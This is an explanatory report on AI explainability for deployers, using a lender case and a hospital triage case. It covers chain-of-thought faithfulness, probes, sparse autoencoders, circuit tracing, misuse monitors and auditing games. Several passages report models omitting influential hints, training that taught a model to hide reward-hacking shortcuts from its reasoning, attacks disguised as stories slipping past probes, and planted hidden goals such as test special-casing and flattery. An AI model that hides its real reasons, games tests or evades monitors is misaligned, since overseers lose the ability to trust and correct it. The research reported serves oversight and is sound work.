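In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

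Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. Across the 12 models, Young found a rate of 53.9% for hints that relied on the models' tendency to agree with the user. All these percentages are approximate, because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. This result matters particularly to deployers because products often show users only the answer, or a short summary of the reasoning. The nurse in Case B could therefore receive a reason that leaves out something the model wrote in its reasoning.

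Hints are artificial, but similar problems arise without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what a large network computed. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and checked whether it still affected the answer, for example by replacing it with three dots. In some models, more than half of this reasoning passed at least one such check.

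They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly to see whether the hint would appear. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time, though two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata. So incompleteness explains some of the omissions, but probably not all.

This objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning as evidence about a model, but it is less useful to a deployer that owes someone reasons. If the professor's remark decided the answer, an account that omits it leaves out the principal reason, even if the rest is accurate. A lender could not defend a notice by arguing that the true reason would have appeared in one of 16 drafts.

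### When training changes the reasons

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but does not work.

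*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

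This was one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Training rewarded the model for not mentioning shortcuts, which is easier than not taking them. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage in which Google says it avoids using the output of its monitoring systems as a training signal. The hospital in Case B could create the same problem by asking its vendor to train the model until nurses approve of its reasons. The nurses' approval would rise, but the reasons might have less to do with the labels.

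A plausible account can also mislead whoever checks it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another for violations. The checking model missed 19% of violations when given only a record of the other model's actions, and 51% when also given its full reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of records or explained the result. In other published tests, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

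The hospital can get firmer evidence by using the counterfactual method. If the model's stated reason for marking a message urgent is breathlessness, staff can delete the mention of it, send the message again and see whether the label changes. They should run both versions several times, since a language model's answers may vary between runs. A changed label would show that the deleted phrase mattered, but the result would be harder to interpret if the label stayed the same, because another symptom might have been enough on its own.

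Staff can also run their own hint test by adding a line such as "my daughter says this can wait" to a few hundred old messages and finding the ones where the label drops from urgent to routine. If the model's stated reasons for those messages rarely mention the added line, nurses should treat the model's reasons as suggestions about where to look in a message, and the hospital should not send them to patients as an explanation.

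### Whether explanations improve decisions

Organisations often justify explanations by saying staff will use them to catch the model's mistakes. Controlled trials give this claim limited support, and some of the clearest evidence against it involves a model whose workings anyone could read.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used two or eight inputs. Some groups saw how it weighted them, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference between groups came from the presentation.

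People who could see how the two-input model worked were better at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions any more closely, although doing so would have improved their own estimates. When the model greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see how it worked corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

The later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted people. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the model's workings also corrected its mistakes better when they had made their own estimates before seeing the model. Pointing out unusual cases and asking people to estimate first require no access to the model's internals, so a hospital could do both with a closed component.

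Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help when people and the AI are about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when the AI showed its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also gave an explanation, which was not a significant difference. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

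Those participants were members of the public, and professionals might use explanations better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, on 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's risk score with one of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation or none, in random order. No kind of explanation made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the participants more confident. This is the closest trial to Case A, and it suggests that a loan officer who sees the contributions may become surer of a wrong refusal.

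Results in medicine are more mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, compared the diagnoses 76 dermatologists made when they saw only an AI's prediction with those they made when they also saw an explanation. The explanation raised their average accuracy, counting cancers and harmless moles equally, from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

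*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Seeing an AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. When the parts of the image that had influenced the AI were also highlighted, accuracy rose to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In another trial the review covers, with 118 non-experts, counterfactual explanations beat two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but better results on these measures don't show that people made better decisions.

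*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations helped in five of the 13 medical studies that compared performance, made no difference in six and did harm in two. In some studies, explanations acted as a safeguard by lowering clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found a similar benefit among members of the public reading radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation moved the reader towards the right answer.

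An explanation can expose an error, but a deployer can't assume that it will. That seems to depend on whether the reader knows enough to spot a bad reason and has time to look for one. A lender owes applicants an explanation whether or not it helps the loan officer, but a lender that also relies on explanations to catch mistakes should measure whether they do.

Case B's hospital could do this with old messages that the model mislabelled and clinicians have since dealt with. It would mix them into a practice queue, show the model's reasons to half the nurses, and compare how many errors each half catches. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, each half would need to review nearly 400 mislabelled messages, and more if the nurses differ widely in skill.

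## Inspecting the inside of a large model

The hospital in Case B may learn from the practice queue that stated reasons don't help nurses catch the model's errors, but it still won't know why the model makes them. To find out, someone would have to record the model's activations, look for patterns in them and test whether those patterns affect its output. Each step requires access that vendors seldom give customers.

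### What each kind of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques an auditor can use with each kind of access. The table restates that list as questions.

| What the auditor has | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often does the model fail on the inputs tried? Can people find inputs that make it fail? |
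| Output probabilities | How close was the model to a different answer? Which changes to the input push it towards one? |
| Activations | Do the model's internal numbers register a given condition, such as chest pain? |
| Weights, with freedom to alter the model | Which internal steps cause an output? Which unwanted abilities return after a little retraining? |
| Training data and documentation | Where might a fault have come from? What has the provider already tested? |

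Access to training data and documentation is separate from other kinds of access, so an auditor may have all of a model's weights without knowing what data the provider trained it on.

An outputs-only test can prove that a fault exists, but it can't rule out faults on inputs that nobody tried. It also doesn't show which part of the product produced an output. Suppose Case B's vendor runs a filter that marks any message containing "chest pain" as urgent before the model reads it. Testers would attribute the filter's work to the model, and the hospital might discover the error only when a patient wrote "my chest hurts" and the model didn't mark the message as urgent.

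Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show what access to activations adds to an audit. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Outputs alone only let the auditor compare many answers, but with activations the auditor can use a classifier to check whether the model represents the user's politics internally. If no classifier can recover that information from the activations, the model can't be tailoring its answers to it. This would be stronger evidence than many matching answers, but one simple classifier's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it is absent.

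*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outputs-only access as the minimum for an audit. With this access, auditors can run the same test on any type of model and see how the system behaves, while exposing less of the provider's proprietary information. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access, so its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

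Case B's hospital has the narrowest access in the table. It receives a label without a probability, so it can't tell a confident "routine" from an uncertain one. Most inspection methods need weights and activations, so, as Orgad and colleagues observe, they largely can't be used on the powerful proprietary models that cause the most concern. The hospital could reasonably start by asking for probabilities and documentation, since the vendor can supply both without sharing its weights. It could then send messages whose labels have low probabilities to a nurse.

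### Getting access to a hosted model

The vendor could inspect the model for the hospital. The hospital might send it 200 urgent messages that the model had labelled routine and ask what their activations have in common. The vendor has the weights and already receives the patients' messages, but the hospital would have to trust its report. The hospital could check the report by holding back another 50 mislabelled messages and seeing whether the finding applies to them too.

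An outside auditor would be more independent, but the vendor may fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor could run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. The auditor might develop the analysis on a mock model, then submit the program for the vendor to run on the real one. These interfaces are difficult to design because someone could reconstruct the weights from harmless-looking results, such as a weight multiplied by the activation that feeds into it.

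The auditor could also work in a secure room on the vendor's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in a similar way. Financial auditing offers a legal precedent, with confidentiality clauses in contracts and laws against conflicts of interest.

The hospital could instead run an open-weights model, which anyone may download, on its own computers. It would then have the weights and activations, though often not the training data, and nobody could replace the model without its agreement. But it would also have to run and secure the system itself. Inspecting an open model would reveal little about a vendor's closed one.

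In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, propose a compromise. A laboratory could keep its frontier model closed, but the law would require it to release a small "analog" within one to three months of releasing the model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, learn from the same data, and then train further to imitate the large model. The researchers estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

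The proposal works only if findings about a small model also hold for the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a planted "back door", a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour. The experimenters found a change to the activations that disabled the trigger in a model with half a billion parameters. When they translated that change for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, changes found in models with 1 or 3 billion parameters also worked in a model with 8 billion.

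The widest of these gaps is eightfold, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The experiments also show only that a fix can carry over, not that both models compute an answer in the same way. Researchers might learn from an analog how a family of models handles a phrase like "no chest pain", but the hospital couldn't use it to find out which messages the full model gets wrong.

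### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose Case B's vendor wants to detect messages that describe breathlessness, whatever label the model gives them. It would build a probe in four steps:

1. Clinicians mark which messages in a sample describe breathlessness.
2. The vendor runs each message through the model and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle. The model computes a list of activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the simplest probes average these lists into one.
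3. A standard fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the marked messages from the rest.
4. The vendor chooses a threshold above which the probe raises a flag, then tests the probe on new messages.

The formula for a linear probe is:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

Here x₁ to x_d are the averaged activations, the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three activations, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and b is −1. A message with activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8 gives a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. One with activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 gives a sum of −1.3 and a score of 0.21. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe flags only the first message. The arithmetic is the same in a large model, but the sum has thousands of terms.

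According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough to train a linear probe, and developers almost always use synthetic ones.

The threshold should reflect which error does more harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many legitimate users. A hospital looking for missed emergencies would probably give more weight to a missed case than to a false alarm.

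A false-alarm limit also needs enough harmless examples to support it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a procedure that sets a threshold only if the data support the promised limit with 95% confidence. One of its four settings had 23 independent harmless examples, and the procedure set no threshold there, even for a 10% limit. A probe with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on 23 examples about 9% of the time, so even a result of zero false alarms would not have given 95% confidence.

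A probe detects a condition but does not explain the model. A high score means the activations contain information about breathlessness, but the model may not use that information when it chooses a label. If the probe detects breathlessness in a message that the model labelled routine, the vendor knows that the model picked up the symptom and that the fault probably lies in a later step. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a way to trace which internal steps produced a probe's score, which would explain how the model picked up the symptom.

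Detecting an error doesn't always help anyone to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Adjusting the activations failed to correct the hallucinations in all seven models. In all but the smallest models, the confidence a model assigned to its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe did. The hospital might therefore gain as much from the label probabilities as from a probe, at least for this kind of error.

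### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without being given any in advance. To do this, it has to separate unrelated concepts that often share a single unit of the network, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of them zero. It then uses that list to rebuild the activations as closely as it can. In its simplest form, training minimises this quantity:

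‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, x̂. The second is a penalty that grows with the numbers in the list, which can't be negative, and is scaled by λ. If λ is 0.1, an entry with a strength of 2 adds 0.2 to the total, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared difference by more than 0.2. This pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few entries.

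Each entry in the list is a feature. It has a strength, which shows how active the feature is at a given point in the text, and a fixed pattern that it adds to the rebuilt activations. To name a feature, researchers read the passages where it is strongest. If those passages include "can't catch my breath", "wheezing" and "winded on the stairs", they might call it "breathing difficulty".

A feature's name is a guess until somebody tests it. One test is to give the name to a person or a language model, ask them to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and compare the predictions with its measured activations. Another is to turn the feature up or down while the model runs. If turning down "breathing difficulty" changes labels from urgent to routine, the feature affects the model's decision.

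Named features let an analyst detect many conditions at once, including some nobody thought to look for. The second test adds evidence of cause and effect. But the features alone don't show how the model gets from the patient's words to "breathing difficulty", or from that feature to a label.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is meant to fill in those steps. The version Anthropic published in March 2025 starts by building a more readable copy of the model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons, which process it at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made the copy by replacing the multilayer perceptrons with transcoders.

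A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from its input, so analysts can follow one feature's effect on another through the block. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders on an image-generating model were about as accurate as autoencoders with equally few active features, or slightly more accurate. In Anthropic's version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later block, which makes the circuits simpler.

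The copy is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest copy of a small research model, its top prediction for the next token matched the original's 50% of the time on prompts that excluded the most predictable ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the copy by adding an error term wherever its numbers differ from the original's and by reusing the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy reproduces the original's output exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

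The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the prompt's tokens and the active features lead to the output. To calculate how much one feature contributes to another, they multiply the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. In the graph, all the contributions to "Texas" add up to that feature's total input.

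Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other points tenfold while reducing the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so analysts group related features by hand.

All of this describes the copy, so the last step is an experiment on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) not only swapped Texas for California in their work on the Dallas question, but also suppressed, one at a time, the groups of features they had already named. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features for naming a capital, as the graph had predicted. They also found that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside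 the two-step route.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began that line. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" affected the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break. A reader could not tell from the finished poem whether the model planned the rhyme or found it at the last moment. The researchers found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

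Circuit tracing comes closest of the three methods to a mechanistic account. Its main gap is that it doesn't explain attention. The graph shows that information moved from one token to another, but not why. This could matter in Case B, where the model has to connect "no" with "pain" to read "no chest pain since Tuesday" correctly.

### What an analyst's hours buy

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic said at the time that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, an analyst would need 300 hours to trace 100 of Case B's mislabelled messages, and might understand about 25 of them. Many patients write messages longer than tens of words,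 so the actual number could be lower.

Since then, more people have been able to use the method, and software now does some of the reading. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weights models.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the description of a graph from start to finish. It groups features that play similar roles, writes a description of each group and scores how well the description predicts the group's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weights model, it found groups responsible for a trick that made the model give harmful advice.

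*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) lets users ask questions about a graph in plain language. An ordinary AI agent with no special training reads the graph and answers them. On three tasks, the agent did as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a language model grouped features into sets as interpretable as those made by people. On questions like the one about Dallas, it identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers also had it annotate 1,000 graphs, and a second model picked out the ones worth a person's attention. This makes it practical to search many prompts for unusual behaviour. But the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for in the capitals questions, and someone investigating a misrouted patient message would not.

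Tools that help people read graphs faster can't recover what the replacement model failed to capture, so they should reduce the hours per circuit by much more than they raise the share of prompts that a graph can explain.

### Inspection in working products

The best-documented uses of inspection in working products are probes for detecting misuse. They add little computation because they read activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of operations needed to check one token of a 27-billion-parameter model's text. A probe reading every layer needs about 377,000, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

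Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that long inputs were the main difficulty. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, because a few harmful lines hardly affect the average. The researchers' preferred probe, which uses the highest weighted average over any ten-token stretch, missed 3% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests.

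That probe did much worse against disguised attacks. It missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a classifier. The researchers therefore recommend using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. This combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a slightly lower weighted error, although the margins of uncertainty for the error overlap.

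Anthropic uses a similar design to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either one alone. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

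Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computing, down from 23.7% for the company's first system, which had no probe. Much of the saving comes from the probe, since a version that used a small language model as the first stage instead added about eight times as much computing. Anthropic had already found, in tests published in 2025, that a classifier reusing the model's activations could slightly outperform a separate one that added about 25% to the computing.

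The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measures the delay that a probe-based safety filter adds to another language model, Ling-3.0-flash. The table compares these running costs but leaves out the cost of building the monitors.

| Monitor | What researchers measured | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Saving activations only, on a Qwen 7B model (*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*) | Processing time, without the probe itself | Too small to detect for one request; 0.067% for eight at once |
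| Probe on Ling-3.0-flash (*SingProbe Technical Report*) | Delay per token | Under 0.5% |
| The same probe, also reading the user's message | Delay before the first token | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| Probe followed by a classifier (Anthropic) | Computing | About 1% |
| Earlier classifiers without a probe (Anthropic) | Computing | 23.7% |

Ordinary changes in how a provider runs its model also seem to affect probes little. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and found that their classifications stayed largely the same when the numerical precision or the number of requests processed together changed.

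These monitors detect a condition but don't explain why the model responds as it does. Their overhead is also low only if a machine handles the alarms. If a probe in Case B flagged 5.5% of messages for further review, as Anthropic's did, and nurses had to read them, they would have 55,000 more messages a year, which would take about 1,800 hours at two minutes each.

Providers can also inspect a model before releasing it and report the results in its system card, a document published with the model. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 safety audit of Claude, in which Anthropic analysed the model's internal activations, as one of the relatively few cases where interpretability work has led to a specific action of demonstrated value. If auditors just read the activations, they can only detect a condition, but if they also change the activations and observe the effect, they can begin to explain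 the model. Case B's vendor would need to repeat the work for each new version.

Banks are interested in inspection too. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), by two analysts at Barclays, applied sparse autoencoders and related methods to language models for financial work such as judging the tone of news and detecting fraud. The analysts believed this was the first use of mechanistic interpretability in finance. They discussed their method for monitoring AI in an October 2026 podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

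With named features, a bank could see which concepts were active when a model judged a news story to be negative, which is more informative than an alarm alone. This would not show that the concepts affected the judgement unless somebody also showed that changing those features changes it. A bank considering the method would need to measure its error rate and running cost on its own models. If it rents a hosted model, as Case B's hospital does, it would also need the provider's help to see any activations.

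## Checking whether an inspection can be relied on

Suppose Case B's vendor inspects its model and reports that a fault in the early layers causes the mislabelled messages. Before acting on this, the hospital group should ask whether a second analyst would reach the same conclusion, whether the finding matches what the model computes, whether it reveals anything that ordinary tests would miss, and whether it helps repair the model. Researchers have begun to measure all four, mostly on small models or on faults they planted.

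### Whether a second analyst would agree

An analyst looking for a circuit must make many choices, such as how to disable part of the network, how to score what remains, and how large the circuit may be. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices change what a provider would tell a regulator.

The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and a task that researchers have studied for years. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published work: seven ways of searching for a circuit, seven ways of disabling parts of the model, four ways of corrupting the text, four scoring metrics, three size thresholds, two sets of prompts and five random samples of those prompts.

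One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced one, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of which layers matter most and how widely the behaviour is spread. A provider might file such a statement under Annex IV.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, which Mahale calls the flip rate. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is in the early layers and spread over many parts. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is in the late layers and in few parts. These statements contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task.

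A smaller example shows how the measure works. Suppose ten analysts inspect a model, and five of them blame the early layers, three the late layers and two the middle layers. Pairing each analyst with each of the other nine gives 90 pairs, counting both orders. The analysts agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. In general:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

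Here N is the number of analysts and n_c is the number who give statement c. The largest share is 5 out of 10, or 0.50.

Mahale proposes that a provider should file such evidence only if the largest share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. At the loosest tolerance in the study, 0.20, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. The example and GPT-2's 41.1% both fail this test. Even this criterion allows considerable disagreement. If eight analysts gave one statement and two gave another, the flip rate would still be 0.36.

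The provider would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and report how many lead to the same statement. The regulator would then not have to decide which settings are correct. But a provider could raise its score by listing few settings, so an outside body would probably have to write the list.

Agreeing on one setting in advance helps less than one might hope:

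| What Mahale held constant | Flip rate that remained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The way of disabling parts | 70.1% |
| The scoring metric | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from circuits of different sizes. At the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 connections, every combination gave the same statement. But GPT-2 small has only 32,491 connections in this analysis, so a circuit of 10,000 includes nearly a third of them and explains little.

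The study covers one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned to test a second model but had not yet done so, and nobody knows whether larger models would give a higher or lower flip rate. The thresholds also removed results unevenly, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the remaining results. In Mahale's comparison, the circuits still did better than randomly drawn circuits of the same size, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%.

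The result directly affects only providers that choose to file a circuit as evidence, but the problem extends to plainer statements. Mahale tested statements that told people affected by a decision which part of the input mattered. Even when only two answers were possible, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs.

### When several explanations fit

Two analysts can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. Mahale builds on work by Méloux and colleagues, who concluded that more than one explanation of a behaviour can meet the field's own criteria. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be directly compared because their methods differed.

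The GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. Mahale checked because other researchers have found circuits that look different but do the same thing, much as the Clock and the Pizza may be variants of one method. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. When each circuit ran on its own, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right.

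Whether a deployer needs to choose between competing explanations depends on what it plans to do. If two explanations of Case B's model both predict that deleting the word "no" will change a label, the hospital can test that prediction and use it without choosing between them. If the explanations trace a fault to different parts of the network, the vendor should not alter either part until an experiment has shown which explanation is right.

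### Whether the finding matches the computation

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives an example of such an experiment. Part of a medical model becomes active when a patient is 72. It might detect age or risk factors in general. To find out, an analyst can test the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. A developer who skipped this test and removed the part to correct an age bias might also remove the model's legitimate assessment of risk.

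Activation patching tests whether a part of the network contributes to an output. Suppose Case B's model gives a message about chest pain a 90% probability of being urgent, and the same message about knee pain 20%. The analyst runs the knee-pain message again, but copies in one part's activations from the chest-pain run. If the probability rises to 60%, the part has a score of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The analyst then removes each part of the proposed circuit in turn to check that the circuit needs it.

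The score depends on the comparison. If the analyst had replaced "chest pain" with "a repeat prescription", a different part might have ranked first. Lan and colleagues warn that changing the metric can also reorder the parts, and that copied activations can put a network into a state it would never reach in normal use. A survey by Miller and colleagues, which Mahale cites, found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices. A vendor that reports one faithfulness score should therefore also report how much it changes under other reasonable settings.

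Lan and colleagues list further safeguards that a hospital could ask about even if it can't see the model:

- Run the same method on a network with random weights. If the explanation looks just as convincing, the method is producing it regardless of what the model has learned.
- Test the explanation on a random sample of inputs, including new kinds of input, and report the failures.
- Check how often a named feature misses its concept. A "breathing difficulty" feature may stay inactive for some breathless patients because a narrower feature has taken over those cases.
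- Follow any result from a probe with an experiment that changes the activations.

### Whether inspection finds what tests miss

Even a sound explanation may add nothing to what a good test would have found. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and three of the four teams discovered this.

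Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to finding the goal. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

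In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring one country's interests or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt.

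With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The tools that helped most did not use the model's internals:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
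| Prefilling | The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the first three tools, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Without that help, they worked no better than chat.

Honesty steering was the worst of the five tools that used model internals. On average, the five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they did help in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, compared with 15 in 16 for both text completion and prefilling.

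Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the agent, and think more capable agents may use such evidence better. They also note that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally.

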